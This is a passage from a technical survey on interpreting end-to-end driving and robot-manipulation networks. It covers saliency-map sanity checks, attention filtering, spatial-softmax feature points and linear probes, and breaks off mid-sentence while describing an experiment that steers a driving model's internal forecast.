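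Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and found them strikingly similar. They could explain this for a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern changes at an edge but stays constant across a uniform area, so even random filters trace outlines. In a road scene, the strong outlines are lane lines, kerbs, the undersides of cars and the border between asphalt and grass, which are also the features an engineer hopes to see highlighted.

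They did not test VisualBackProp, and there appears to be no published run of the checks on it. Randomising PilotNet from the output downwards would begin with the three fully connected layers, and the mask would not change until the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. What would happen then is unknown. The masks from successive stages of training suggest that the convolutional weights do matter, but the mask has no negative values, so it could not show the loss of sign that exposed the two mixed cases. Its likeness to LRP is another reason for doubt, since *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps kept the structure of a bird after several blocks of a network had been randomised. The checks would be easy to run on PilotNet by computing the masks with random convolutional weights, then again for a network trained with the steering labels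 shuffled among the images, and seeing whether the masks still highlight lane lines.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticize these checks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A typical ImageNet photo has one object in the middle, so even a good method may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network because there is nothing else to highlight. They built images from two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the relevant photo for the trained network and both photos for the random one. They still agree that a map that doesn't depend on the network is useless for explaining it. Their design suggests that a scene with two equally sharp lines, only one of which should affect the steering, would test driving networks better than a plain road. The ignored crosswalk comes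 close to this, but NVIDIA did not show a mask of the same scene from an untrained network.

One later study gives indirect evidence that the masks contain useful information. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a copy of PilotNet on 54,000 frames and then trained a second network to predict the first one's steering errors. For steering-wheel angles up to 30 degrees, the second network caught 42% of the errors above five degrees when given VisualBackProp masks and 18% when given camera images. For angles between 60 and 90 degrees, it caught 68% with either input. The researchers did not report false alarms, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks. A mask could also help predict an error without highlighting its cause, since a washed-out mask may simply be a sign of a difficult image.

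### Attention maps and causal filtering

Attention avoids one weakness of VisualBackProp because its map is part of the network's own computation. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained PilotNet's five convolutional layers to output features at 200 positions in a 10-by-20 grid. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, then assigned each position i a weight α_i, with the weights adding up to 1. The steering layers received the features multiplied by these weights, so a position with a weight of zero contributed nothing. Kim and Canny trained and tested on three datasets totalling about 16 hours of driving. Adding attention changed the average test error by at most a tenth of a degree.

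The resulting maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, but also trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny grouped the attention into blobs, set the pixels under each blob to zero, and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. If it didn't, they deleted the blob from the map as spurious. This test removed 62% of the blobs in one dataset and 58% in another. The published VisualBackProp masks were never filtered region by region in this way.

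The filter can also err in both directions. It removes one blob at a time, so if either lane line is enough to steer by, deleting just one does no harm and both count as spurious. Conversely, a black polygon pasted onto the road may disturb the network through its own edges, making an irrelevant blob seem to matter. The blobs' positions are also uncertain. Each of the 200 cells stands for an 8-by-8 block of pixels, but with PilotNet's filters its features depend on a patch about 61 pixels across, so a cell beside a car can contain information about the car. The blobs' size depends partly on the strength the researchers chose for a penalty that encourages attention to spread. Versions trained with three different strengths produced visibly different maps with almost the same steering error.

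Attention does not always produce a readable map. Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, added ordinary attention to a driving network at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, and found that the maps were vague and the network drove less accurately. They got sharper maps, often centred on particular vehicles, by compressing the attended information into a small summary. Because their network received a top-down drawing of lanes and already detected objects instead of a camera image, the maps show which objects it relied on but are no evidence that driving networks learn to find objects in pixels.

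*Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations at equal area, the control missing from the PilotNet test. Its networks judged from two camera frames whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. The researchers masked either the highest-ranked whole objects or the highest-ranked individual pixels, always covering the same share of the image, and measured how much the networks' decisions changed. They concluded that object-based explanations were more faithful to the networks than those from plain gradients, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM.

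That result doesn't establish that the driving networks represent objects internally, because the object boxes came from outside the networks. Scattered pixel masks may leave enough of a car visible for the network to respond to it, while a box removes the car completely. In that case, the network's decisions would depend on cars, but no layer would need to group a car's pixels into one object or represent its position separately from its class.

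## Feature points in robot manipulation policies

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) at the University of California, Berkeley trained a network to control one arm of a PR2 research robot from camera images. Unlike the driving networks discussed so far, this network had a layer whose output a person could read directly as positions in the image. All of the network's visual information passed through 32 image points, and after training many of these points lay on the objects the robot was handling.

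Only part of the network's ability to estimate pose came from learning the tasks, because the researchers designed the point layer and had already trained the vision layers to predict object pose.

### How a feature map becomes a point

Twenty times a second, the network received a colour image together with the arm's joint angles, the position of its hand and the velocities of both. It output a torque for each of the arm's seven joints. It did not receive the target object's position, so it had to infer it from the image.

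The last of its three convolutional layers produces 32 feature maps, each 109 cells wide and 109 high. Write a_cij for the activation of map c at row i and column j. An operation called a spatial softmax turns each map into a set of positive weights that add up to 1:

s_cij = exp(a_cij) / Σ_i'j' exp(a_ci'j')

The network then uses these weights to average the image positions (x_ij, y_ij) of all the cells:

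f_cx = Σ_ij s_cij · x_ij
f_cy = Σ_ij s_cij · y_ij

The pair (f_cx, f_cy) is the feature point for map c. Using one point per map reduces about 380,000 activations to 32 points, or 64 numbers. Fully connected layers then compute the torques from these 64 numbers and the readings from the arm.

In a map with a single row of three cells at positions −1, 0 and 1, activations of 0, 0 and 2.08 give weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the point is −0.1 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.7, close to the most active cell. If the two end cells are equally active instead, their positions cancel and the point is 0. A filter that responds to mugs could therefore put its point on the bare table between two of them. A map with no activity also gives 0, because its three weights are equal.

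When only one cell in the full-size map is active, the other 11,880 have an activation of 0 but each still adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. The active cell therefore needs an activation of about 9.4 to outweigh them. Below that, the point lies closer to the middle of the image than to the feature the filter detected, so the coordinate depends on how strongly the filter responds as well as where it responds.

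These formulas don't require a feature point to mark the same part of an object in every image, as a keypoint does. It might do so anyway, but that has to be checked.

### What came before training on the tasks

Levine and colleagues trained the vision layers in three stages. They started by copying the first layer's filters from a network trained to classify ImageNet photos. Next, the robot held the target object in its left gripper and moved it around while the camera took about 1,000 pictures. Software calculated the object's pose from the gripper's position, and the vision layers learned to predict that pose as three points in space. Finally, they attached the control layers and trained the whole network on the tasks. Simple controllers that were given the object's position learned to do each task from several starting positions, and the network learned to reproduce their torques from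 the images.

The researchers also used the pose stage to compare architectures. The mean error was 1.30 cm with the spatial softmax and averaging, 2.59 cm when a learned layer replaced the averaging, and 4.75 cm when a learned layer replaced both steps. The error of this last version fell to 3.71 cm with max-pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping only the largest activation in each neighbourhood. Because the researchers had trained the network on pose labels, the object's pose could be decoded from the 64 coordinates to within about a centimetre before the network had learned any task.

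To measure what training on the tasks added, they compared the full policy with two versions whose vision layers kept their weights from the pose stage. The "pose features" version passed the feature points to newly trained control layers. The "pose prediction" version passed on only the predicted pose, as a modular stack would. Each cell below gives success rates in per cent for object positions used in training, new positions, and scenes with visual distractors.

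| Task | End-to-end | Pose features | Pose prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 100 / 100 / 100 | 89 / 88 / 83 | 56 / 58 / 67 |
| Insert a block into a shape-sorting cube | 96 / 92 / 88 | 70 / 83 / 40 | 0 / 0 / no result |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 91 / 87 / 78 | 62 / 75 / 53 | 9 / 18 / no result |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 89 / 83 / 63 | 56 / 58 / 28 | no result |

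The pose-prediction version did badly partly because its pose estimate was off by about a centimetre, while several of the tasks allow an error of only a few millimetres. The comparison with pose features is more informative, since both versions have the same architecture and differ in whether task training could change the vision layers. End-to-end training has a modest advantage in new positions, with 10 successes in 12 trials on the bottle task against 7 for the pose-features version. The advantage is much larger with distractors, where the end-to-end policy inserted the block in 35 of 40 trials and the pose-features version in 16.

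### Where the points fell

Levine and colleagues drew the feature points on the camera images. The end-to-end policies placed them on the target objects and on the robot's gripper and arm, often at distinctive places such as the left pole of the clothes rack and the left corners of the cube. On the bottle task, the policy marked the bottle's left and right sides and its cap, whereas the pose-trained network marked only the right edge. The policy also ignored a second bottle in the background, although no such distractor had appeared in training.

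The end-to-end policies had more feature points on the target and the arm, and fewer on the background, than the pose-trained network. This fits the success rates, since a network that relies on the background should perform worse when the background changes. The researchers concluded that training produced "goal-driven visual features that differ from those learned for object localization".

That conclusion partly supports and partly undermines the idea that the network rediscovered a pose estimator. Task training kept the points on the things a pose estimator would have to find, and added some. But the network started out with pose information, and training moved its points away from the arrangement that pose labels had produced. Nobody reported fitting a probe for object pose to the final points, as later researchers did with large robot models, so it is unclear whether the policy still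 contained the full pose or only the parts its task required.

The points meet the other two grades of representation in a limited sense. They are explicit because the architecture outputs coordinates, and the policy as a whole must use them because image information can reach the torques only through them. This does not show whether the policy uses a particular point. The point on the bottle cap, for example, may guide the hand or have no effect on it. Levine and colleagues did not report moving or removing single points to find out.

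The later simulation study *Self-Supervised Correspondence in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Florence, Manuelli and Tedrake, 2019) left out the pose stage and trained a similar network with 16 feature points purely to imitate demonstrations. The network reached a box that varied only in position in 43% of trials, and a box that also rotated in 32%. It pushed a box successfully every time but a plate in only 5.5% of trials. When the researchers replaced the learned points with the true image coordinates of points on the object, the network succeeded in 92% to 100% of trials on all four tasks, so most of the failures came from the visual layers.

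Florence and colleagues also tried a much deeper vision network, which predicted the demonstrated movements more accurately but succeeded in only 3.3% of trials with the rotating box. They got better results by training a network to give the same numerical description to the same spot on an object in different camera views. This training required depth images and known camera positions but no human labels. Policies using points found this way succeeded in 87% to 100% of trials. A policy can therefore have a layer of points and be trained extensively on actions without learning points that locate the object well enough.

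### Points learned without actions

Feature points can also settle on objects when the network has no actions to learn from. In *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and is trained to rebuild it. The network compressed each camera image into 16 feature points and rebuilt a small greyscale version of the image from their 32 coordinates alone. Because the points carry positions rather than descriptions of appearance, the network had to record where things were. A second training term penalised sudden changes in a point's velocity.

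The points picked out objects that had moved while the robot was collecting images, and ignored the background. A controller that used them pushed a toy block to within 0.9 cm of its goal on average, compared with 4.6 cm for a controller without vision. It also scooped a bag of rice into a bowl in 9 of 10 attempts, while the controller without vision always failed. Points on task objects are therefore not a sign that a network learned from actions, since the objects were what changed in these images.

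A more conventional autoencoder with a 32-number bottleneck reconstructed the images more accurately, but the controllers trained on its output became unstable. It presumably kept more information about the scene, but in a form that was decodable rather than explicit, so the simple controllers could not use it.

A spatial softmax always outputs exactly one point per map, even when the feature is hidden or appears twice. Finn and colleagues therefore added a test for whether the feature was present. The test summed the softmax weights in a 3-by-3 window around the point and accepted the point only if the total reached 0.95. In a large map with two equal peaks far apart, the point falls between them, where the weights are close to zero, so the test rejects it. While a feature was missing, a Kalman filter estimated the point's position by predicting its motion from earlier measurements.

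They also discarded any point that was not present throughout a two-second recording of the goal scene. Although the network was designed to produce object positions, some of its points had responded to changes in lighting or camera exposure, which help to rebuild an image but carry no information about the objects. Without this pruning, the controller for the block task became unstable.

### Spatial softmax in current policies

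The design is still in use. Diffusion Policy, a popular method from 2023, generates a short sequence of robot movements by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step, guided by the camera image. *The Temporal Trap* (2025) notes that the standard version of Diffusion Policy uses a spatial softmax. The paper compared three methods for condensing image features, and the spatial softmax had the best average success. A configuration file for Diffusion Policy, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, specifies 32 points and an 18-layer image network, ResNet-18, with no pretrained weights. A policy trained this way learns its points without ImageNet or pose labels, which avoids one problem of the 2015 study.

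Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied policies of this kind in *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, also with ResNet-18 trained from scratch. On three short simulated tasks, policies with 32 feature points succeeded in 90% of trials on average, compared with 81% for policies that received the average activation of each map and 71% for those that received all 4,608 activations. The researchers then shuffled the order of the points, in both training and use, while keeping each pair of coordinates together. Average success fell from 90% to 33%. The control layers evidently depend on which filter produced which point, as they would if different points stood for different things, though the experiment does not show what each point stands for.

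Drawing such points on an image can also mislead because a coordinate of 0.7 need not mean that anything lies near the right-hand side. With input of 84 by 84 pixels, the last feature maps of ResNet-18 are only 3 by 3 cells, so the one-row example with positions −1, 0 and 1 is close to the actual computation. In a network this deep, each of the nine cells can depend on the whole image. By adjusting the balance between cells, the network can output whatever number helps to predict the action, which might be the position of a handle or how far the gripper has closed.

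The coarse maps also seem to lose detail. On a task that requires precise insertion and hanging of a tool, Chen and colleagues measured 4.7% success with feature points and 8.7% with all the activations. Taking points from several layers, including earlier ones with finer maps, raised success to 11.3%. All three rates are low, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the points do not encode the object's pose accurately.

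Feature points have another weakness when the camera moves. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open a cabinet and scored how far the door opened relative to an expert's attempt. A policy with a spatial softmax scored 55% with fixed cameras and 33% when camera positions varied in both training and testing. A policy that kept features from every patch of the image, along with each patch's position relative to the robot, scored 69% with fixed cameras and 64% with varied ones.

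This result is easy to overinterpret. Max-pooling, which outputs no coordinates, suffered a similar drop, from 60% to 35%, so the loss may come from compressing the image into one short summary. Even a perfect keypoint's image coordinates would change when the camera moved, so the policy could track the right part of the cabinet in every view without representing that part's position relative to the robot's hand.

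### Policies that receive keypoints

Other recent policies are given their keypoints rather than discovering them, so the meaning of each point is known in advance. In *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning*, Lips, Moletta and colleagues (2026) marked three to six keypoints by hand on a reference picture of each object. Pretrained image models then found the same places in new images, and a depth camera supplied their positions in space. Across five real-world tasks, the resulting policy succeeded in 75% of trials, against 47% for a policy that worked from colour images. When the researchers changed the background or added distracting objects, the keypoint policy succeeded in 70% of trials and the colour-image policy in 10%.

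The image policy averaged its feature maps instead of using a spatial softmax, so these results do not show how keypoints compare with learned feature points. Keypoints are also not clearly the best format, since a policy that received depth maps and object outlines did about as well, at 73%. Lips and colleagues also found that matching failed when something hid part of an object, and that tracked points could drift onto a different object. When objects could face any direction instead of staying within 30 degrees of a standard orientation, success on two tasks fell from 77% to 35% for one keypoint version and from 52% to 47% for the image policy.

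Some methods let the task influence which keypoints the policy receives. *ATK* (2025) searches for the smallest set of tracked points that is enough to predict the right actions, and *AFFORD2ACT* (2025) gives each tracked point a learned weight. *MatchingPolicy* (2026) chooses points by how visible they are and how confidently it can match them. *KeyGen* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns keypoints from unlabelled three-dimensional scans and passes them to a diffusion policy. In all these systems, a separate tracking, matching or keypoint-learning method keeps each point linked to a part of the object. Their success shows that keypoints are useful for control, which makes it plausible that a network would learn them, but it is not evidence that a network trained only on actions does.

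### A test for true keypoints

A feature point should be called a keypoint if it meets three measurable criteria: it follows the same part of an object across views, it disappears or is flagged when that part is hidden, and shifting it changes the robot's action appropriately.

The first measurement is straightforward in a simulator, which provides the exact position of every part of an object. For each feature point, a researcher would find the spot on the object that best matches it in one set of images, then measure how far the point is from that spot in images with new camera positions and object poses. The researcher would also need to repeat the measurement on the untrained network as a baseline, because even a random filter may track a sharp corner.

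Most systematic work on following parts across views has studied points trained for that purpose. *S3K* (2020) trains keypoints to agree across several cameras, and *Self-Supervised Learning of Multi-Object Keypoints for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) evaluates similar keypoints with moving cameras and partly hidden objects. *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (2019) reports that points learned without a task reward stayed stable over thousands of time steps, although its method could not handle moving backgrounds.

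The evidence about feature points inside policies is mainly pictures. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (2026) overlays spatial softmax points on images from three real tasks. *Stereo Multistage Spatial Attention for Real-Time Mobile Manipulation* (2026) shows its method's attention points staying on the relevant objects, while those of an earlier method drift away as the task goes on. If such drift is common, a feature point can look like a keypoint in a single well-chosen frame without staying on the object throughout the task.

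An ordinary spatial softmax fails the second requirement because it outputs a coordinate even when the feature is absent. Finn and colleagues' presence test detects such absences, but they applied it to an autoencoder's points, and the standard policies pass on the coordinates without this test.

The third requirement should be the easiest to check, since a researcher only has to change a few of the 64 numbers. If several points lie on a bottle, moving all of them 10 pixels to the right should make the hand aim correspondingly further right. Moving only one would imply that the bottle had changed shape, so the network's response might be hard to interpret. As a control, the researcher could shift points on the background by the same amount.

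*GuidedAttention* (2026) comes closest to this experiment. Its policy displays the image points it attends to, and a person can correct them while the robot works. Corrections raised success by a further 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task, which is good evidence that the actions depend on the points. But the method guides attention instead of leaving it to action training alone, and a higher success rate does not show that the hand moved in the direction and by the distance the correction implied. *Point Policy* (2025) guarantees such a link by design, because it predicts points on the robot and calculates the movement from them geometrically.

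No published study appears to have run all three checks on the points of a policy trained only on actions. The policies with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch would be good candidates because they already work in simulators and have no pretrained vision layers to account for.

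## Linear probes of driving networks

A spatial softmax gives researchers image coordinates they can check by eye. Most driving networks have no such layer, and their activations are unlabeled numbers. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of those numbers predicts a chosen quantity, such as the car's angle to its lane. Alain and Bengio introduced the method for image networks in 2016, and researchers studying language networks developed it independently the same year.

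Probes have shown that learning to drive from camera images makes hazards, red lights and the car's heading easier to read from a network's activations. However, nobody appears to have probed such a network for lane lines. The most detailed probing study of driving networks used models that receive a list of vehicles and a map instead of images.

### Fitting a probe

The procedure has five steps:

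1. Freeze the trained network, run it on recorded drives, and save one layer's activations h for every frame.
2. Attach the true value y of the quantity to each frame, from a simulator or from human labels.
3. Fit the probe on some of the drives.
4. Measure its error on the other drives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with baseline probes, which read the raw input or an untrained network.

For a number such as lane offset, the probe is

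ŷ = w · h + b

where the weights w and the constant b minimise the squared error, usually with a penalty on large weights. For a category such as "red light" or "no red light", the probe computes one weighted sum per category and picks the largest. If a layer had three activations, 2, 1 and 5, and the probe's weights were 0.3, −0.8 and 0, it would predict 0.6 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.2 m, the lane centre in the earlier example. The weights also define a direction in the activations. Adding a multiple of w to h raises the predicted value, so a fitted probe tells a researcher which way to push the activations in an intervention.

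### Scores that mislead

If a researcher divides driving frames at random into training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognising the stretch of road. A car at 50 km/h moves about 70 cm between frames recorded at 20 frames per second, so almost every test frame has a near-duplicate in the training set with nearly the same label. *MotionMEM* (2026), which probes a robot policy, avoids this leakage by sorting whole episodes into five groups and predicting the labels in each group with a probe fitted on the other four. For a car, separating whole drives may still not be enough, because two drives can use the same street, so the safest test uses drives from a different town.

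Labels that are very common cause another problem. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, sorted road users' speeds into four classes, and 62% of the examples in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset were in the class "low". A probe that always answered "low" would be right 62% of the time. A standard correction, used by Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, is

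a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy expected by chance. Theodoridis and colleagues set c from the number of classes, but the share of the commonest class is a stricter choice. With c = 0.62, Taş and Wagner's speed accuracy of 94.5% becomes 0.86. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, where 53% of examples were "low", their 75.3% becomes 0.47. Both figures assume that the test examples had the same class shares as the whole dataset.

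Rare labels can also make a probe's score look better than it is. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained linear readouts on three frozen end-to-end planners to predict a collision or traffic violation within two seconds, using separate routes for training and testing. On one planner, DriveTransformer, a frame shortly before a failure scored higher than an ordinary frame 83% of the time. But when the alarm was set to go off on at most 5% of ordinary frames, the readout caught only 30% of the frames before a failure. If 8 in every 100 frames preceded a failure, there would be about two false alarms for every correct one.

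A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading out an answer that the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this in language networks. Their real task was to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task they gave every word a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in the network's training could have taught it these labels, so the probe could get them right only by memorising. They defined

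selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more powerful probe was barely more accurate on the real task, and its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network.

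Some researchers object to the design of Hewitt and Liang's control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for such a task just memorises each word's label and guesses the most common label for any word it has not seen. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly the labels can be encoded with them, which doesn't require tuning the probe's size.

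Control tasks also need adapting for driving, because camera frames do not recur the way words do. A researcher could instead give each street a random label and test how well the probe predicts it on new drives through the same streets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, with one random label for all the states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. A second control in the paper shuffles the real labels among the states at one position. The driving equivalent would shuffle lane offsets among the frames from one street, to check that the probe can tell those frames apart.

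Probing an untrained network as well shows how much the training contributed. Hewitt and Liang fed trained word vectors into recurrent layers with random weights, and a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two layers of the trained network. For a road scene, a probe on raw pixels could also come close to one on the trained network, since ALVINN could steer on simple roads even without hidden units.

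### What learning to drive adds

In *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020) made these comparisons with a camera-based driving network. Its main part was ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. They trained it by behaviour cloning, which meant copying the steering, acceleration and braking of an autopilot that drove for about 50 hours in one town in the driving simulator CARLA. Then they froze it and fitted linear probes on about 36,000 labeled images.

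The labels were four affordances, quantities that directly determine what a driver should do. Three were yes-or-no values for whether a pedestrian, a vehicle or a red traffic light affected the car's lane within 10 metres. The fourth was the car's angle to its lane. Xiao and colleagues tested the probes on about an hour of driving in a town that was not in the training data for either the network or the probes.

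The table below gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the yes-or-no labels (higher is better). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right and recall is the share of true cases the probe finds. The last three columns give the average error in the lane angle in degrees, so lower is better.

| Training before the probe | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Red light | Left turn | Straight | Right turn |
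|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 26 | 50 | 42 | 11.38 | 1.85 | 24.68 |
| ImageNet photos | 37 | 75 | 47 | 11.69 | 2.83 | 25.55 |
| Judging whether frames are consecutive | 47 | 53 | 53 | 10.43 | 2.62 | 18.75 |
| Forward model | 50 | 63 | 60 | 5.35 | 0.52 | 6.61 |
| Inverse model | 49 | 78 | 70 | 3.57 | 0.46 | 3.78 |
| Behaviour cloning | 47 | 81 | 75 | 4.89 | 1.24 | 6.25 |

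The inverse model learned to infer which action led from one frame to the next, and the forward model also learned to predict the next internal state. Only the behaviour-cloning network corresponds to an end-to-end policy.

Behaviour cloning improved every score compared with random weights, and it cut the error on right turns by three quarters. This is good evidence that training on actions alone can make driving-related information more explicit. The benefit varied a lot between labels and was clearest for red lights and lane angle. For vehicles, the network trained on ImageNet photos came within 6 points of behaviour cloning, so general image features already provide most of that information. For pedestrians, behaviour cloning did no better than a network trained to judge whether frames were consecutive, a task that involves no actions.

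Those are also the quantities most closely tied to the autopilot's actions. The car's angle to its lane largely determines how it should steer, and a red light means it should brake. A probe for red lights might therefore be reading the network's decision to brake instead of a representation of the light. Suppose that, of 1,000 frames, 100 contain a red light, another 100 a vehicle hazard and another 50 a pedestrian, and that the network brakes only in these 250. A probe that reported a red light whenever the network braked would find all 100 red lights with 40% precision, for an F1 of 57. Probes that did the same for vehicle hazards and pedestrians would score 57 and 33.

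The behaviour-cloning scores are higher than that, so the network probably distinguishes the reasons for braking to some extent. But the shares in this example are invented, and the real ones could give a higher or lower figure. A probe trained on the network's own steering and braking outputs would show how much of the scores those outputs explain, but Xiao and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. The network also received the car's speed and a navigation command, and a low speed is a sign that the autopilot has stopped for something.

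Xiao and colleagues separately compared networks trained on 20 hours of driving by the autopilot with networks trained on 20 hours of random driving. With random driving, the inverse model's F1 for red lights fell from 73 to 59, and its error on right turns rose from 5.06 to 13.14 degrees. They concluded that expert actions are far more useful for learning representations. However, random driving also produces different images, because the car ends up on pavements and in the wrong lane. This difference matters even for the network that only judged whether frames were consecutive. With random driving, its score for red lights fell from 63 to 47, while its score for vehicles rose from 62 to 73.

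### Lane lines and distances

None of the four affordances is the output of a lane detector. The angle label ignores where the car is within its lane, and the hazard labels record only whether something is within 10 metres, not its position or size. No one appears to have published a linear probe for lane offset, lane boundaries, distance to the car in front or image segmentation in a camera network trained only on driving actions. The obvious experiment would be to repeat Xiao and colleagues' study with the lane's centre and width as labels.

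The closest study with camera images, by Theodoridis and colleagues, probed small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. One model had extra training on driving questions, but none was trained to drive. The researchers used the CARLA simulator to make pairs of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way a bicycle was facing. They fitted most of the probes on images from eight simulated towns and tested them on images from a ninth.

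From the middle layers onwards, probes detected the presence of a pedestrian or traffic barrel almost perfectly. Linear probes often could not decode which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing, and all concepts became harder to decode the further away the object was. Some models also failed to correctly use information that a probe could read from their activations, and gave wrong answers to questions about it.

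To save storage, Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the activations over all image patches, which discards most of the information about where things are. A lane line that moves half a metre to the left might barely change such an average. They therefore also tried averaging the left and right parts of the image separately, which made some spatial concepts readable at short distances. A lane probe would probably need finer regions, or access to every patch.

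High scores from decoders more powerful than linear probes are weak evidence that a network represents any particular lane or light, because such decoders can fill in a lot from what driving scenes usually contain. *DRIFT* (2026) feeds a driving network's intermediate features to a language model, which generates text about the scene. With camera features, the text scored 95.4 on SPICE, a measure of agreement with reference text. With features from a laser scanner alone, it scored 94.9, although a laser scanner cannot easily detect the colour of a traffic light.

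### Forecasts of other vehicles

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, asked whether driving models predict where other vehicles will go and whether they plan accordingly. They studied a behaviour-cloning network, which learned to copy recorded human drivers, a reinforcement-learning network, which learned from rewards while practising in a simulator, and SMART, an existing model that predicts the paths of many road users at once.

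None of these models received camera images. The first two took as input the car's own state, a list of up to 127 other vehicles, and the nearest 200 points on a map, each labeled as a lane, road edge, crosswalk or other type. This is roughly what a modular stack's perception stage would output. Probes of these models can test whether they predict how a scene will develop, but not whether they would find vehicles or lanes in pixels.

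Jeon and colleagues divided the area around the car into an 8 by 8 grid of cells, each 12.5 metres across. They trained a linear probe to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds later. They computed an F1 score for each cell and averaged the scores, so rarely occupied cells counted as much as frequently occupied ones. They then subtracted the score of a baseline probe trained on the raw input, and the table gives this difference in percentage points.

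| Training scenes | Behaviour cloning, 1 s | Behaviour cloning, 4 s | Reinforcement learning, 1 s | Reinforcement learning, 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | not trained | not trained |

For behaviour cloning, the one-second gain levelled off after 10,000 scenes. SMART did about as well as the largest behaviour-cloning model at one second and better at longer horizons. The gains are small in absolute terms, since the behaviour-cloning probes never reached an F1 of 10% for other vehicles. Probes for the car's own future position scored above 50%.

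A gain over raw input does not necessarily mean that a network makes forecasts, because even a network with random weights combines its inputs in new ways, and some of those combinations may suit a linear probe better than the original numbers. Jeon and colleagues did not report probes of an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning. The grid is also coarse. A car travelling at less than 45 km/h moves less than one cell's width in a second, so a probe could get many one-second predictions nearly right from the car's current position.

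With more training data, the reinforcement-learning model drove better, but other vehicles' future positions became harder to read from it with a linear probe. Between 1,000 and 10,000 training scenes, the share of drives that reached their goal rose from 88% to 99%, and the rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 6.0% to 2.3%. Over the same range, the probe's advantage shrank for positions one second ahead and disappeared for those four seconds ahead. The model may have learned to discard forecasts it did not need, or it may have stored them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

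More training data did help the models focus on relevant vehicles. With 100 scenes, the probe's advantage over raw input depended little on how close the other vehicle would soon be. With 10,000 or more scenes, the advantage was greater for vehicles that would be nearby a second later. Among nearby vehicles, though, the advantage was similar for those approaching and those moving away.

### Empty roads and late warnings

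Jeon and colleagues removed some or all of the other vehicles at random from 10,000 test scenes to see how the models depended on them. When only the model's own car remained, both the behaviour-cloning and the reinforcement-learning models left the road more often and made worse progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The effect was smaller in models trained on more data.

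Jeon and colleagues concluded that the models partly relied on other vehicles in a spurious way, probably because the training data contained few empty roads. Some of that reliance may be reasonable, because other cars show where the drivable road is. The parked cars highlighted in PilotNet's saliency maps, for example, marked the edge of an unmarked street. Either way, the models' route-following depended partly on the traffic around them.

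Jeon and colleagues also examined the probes' predictions in the seconds before collisions. For each grid cell, they compared the predicted probability of finding a vehicle there with its average over whole drives. For the behaviour-cloning model, the signal was weak and scattered 2 to 4 seconds before impact and became concentrated around the car only in the last second (10 steps). The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, based on far fewer collisions. They concluded that the models detect the critical vehicle too late.

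This analysis includes only drives that ended in a collision, so it leaves out any in which a model predicted a dangerous vehicle early and braked in time. Late warnings may therefore be typical of the models' failures but not of how they handle danger in general. A comparison with near misses would show whether warnings come earlier when a model avoids a collision.

### Changing a forecast inside the network

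To test whether the models use their forecasts, Jeon and colleagues changed a forecast and looked for a change in the car's plan. They took the early-layer activations g for one other vehicle and added the probe directions for the cell l where they wanted the model to expect that vehicle:

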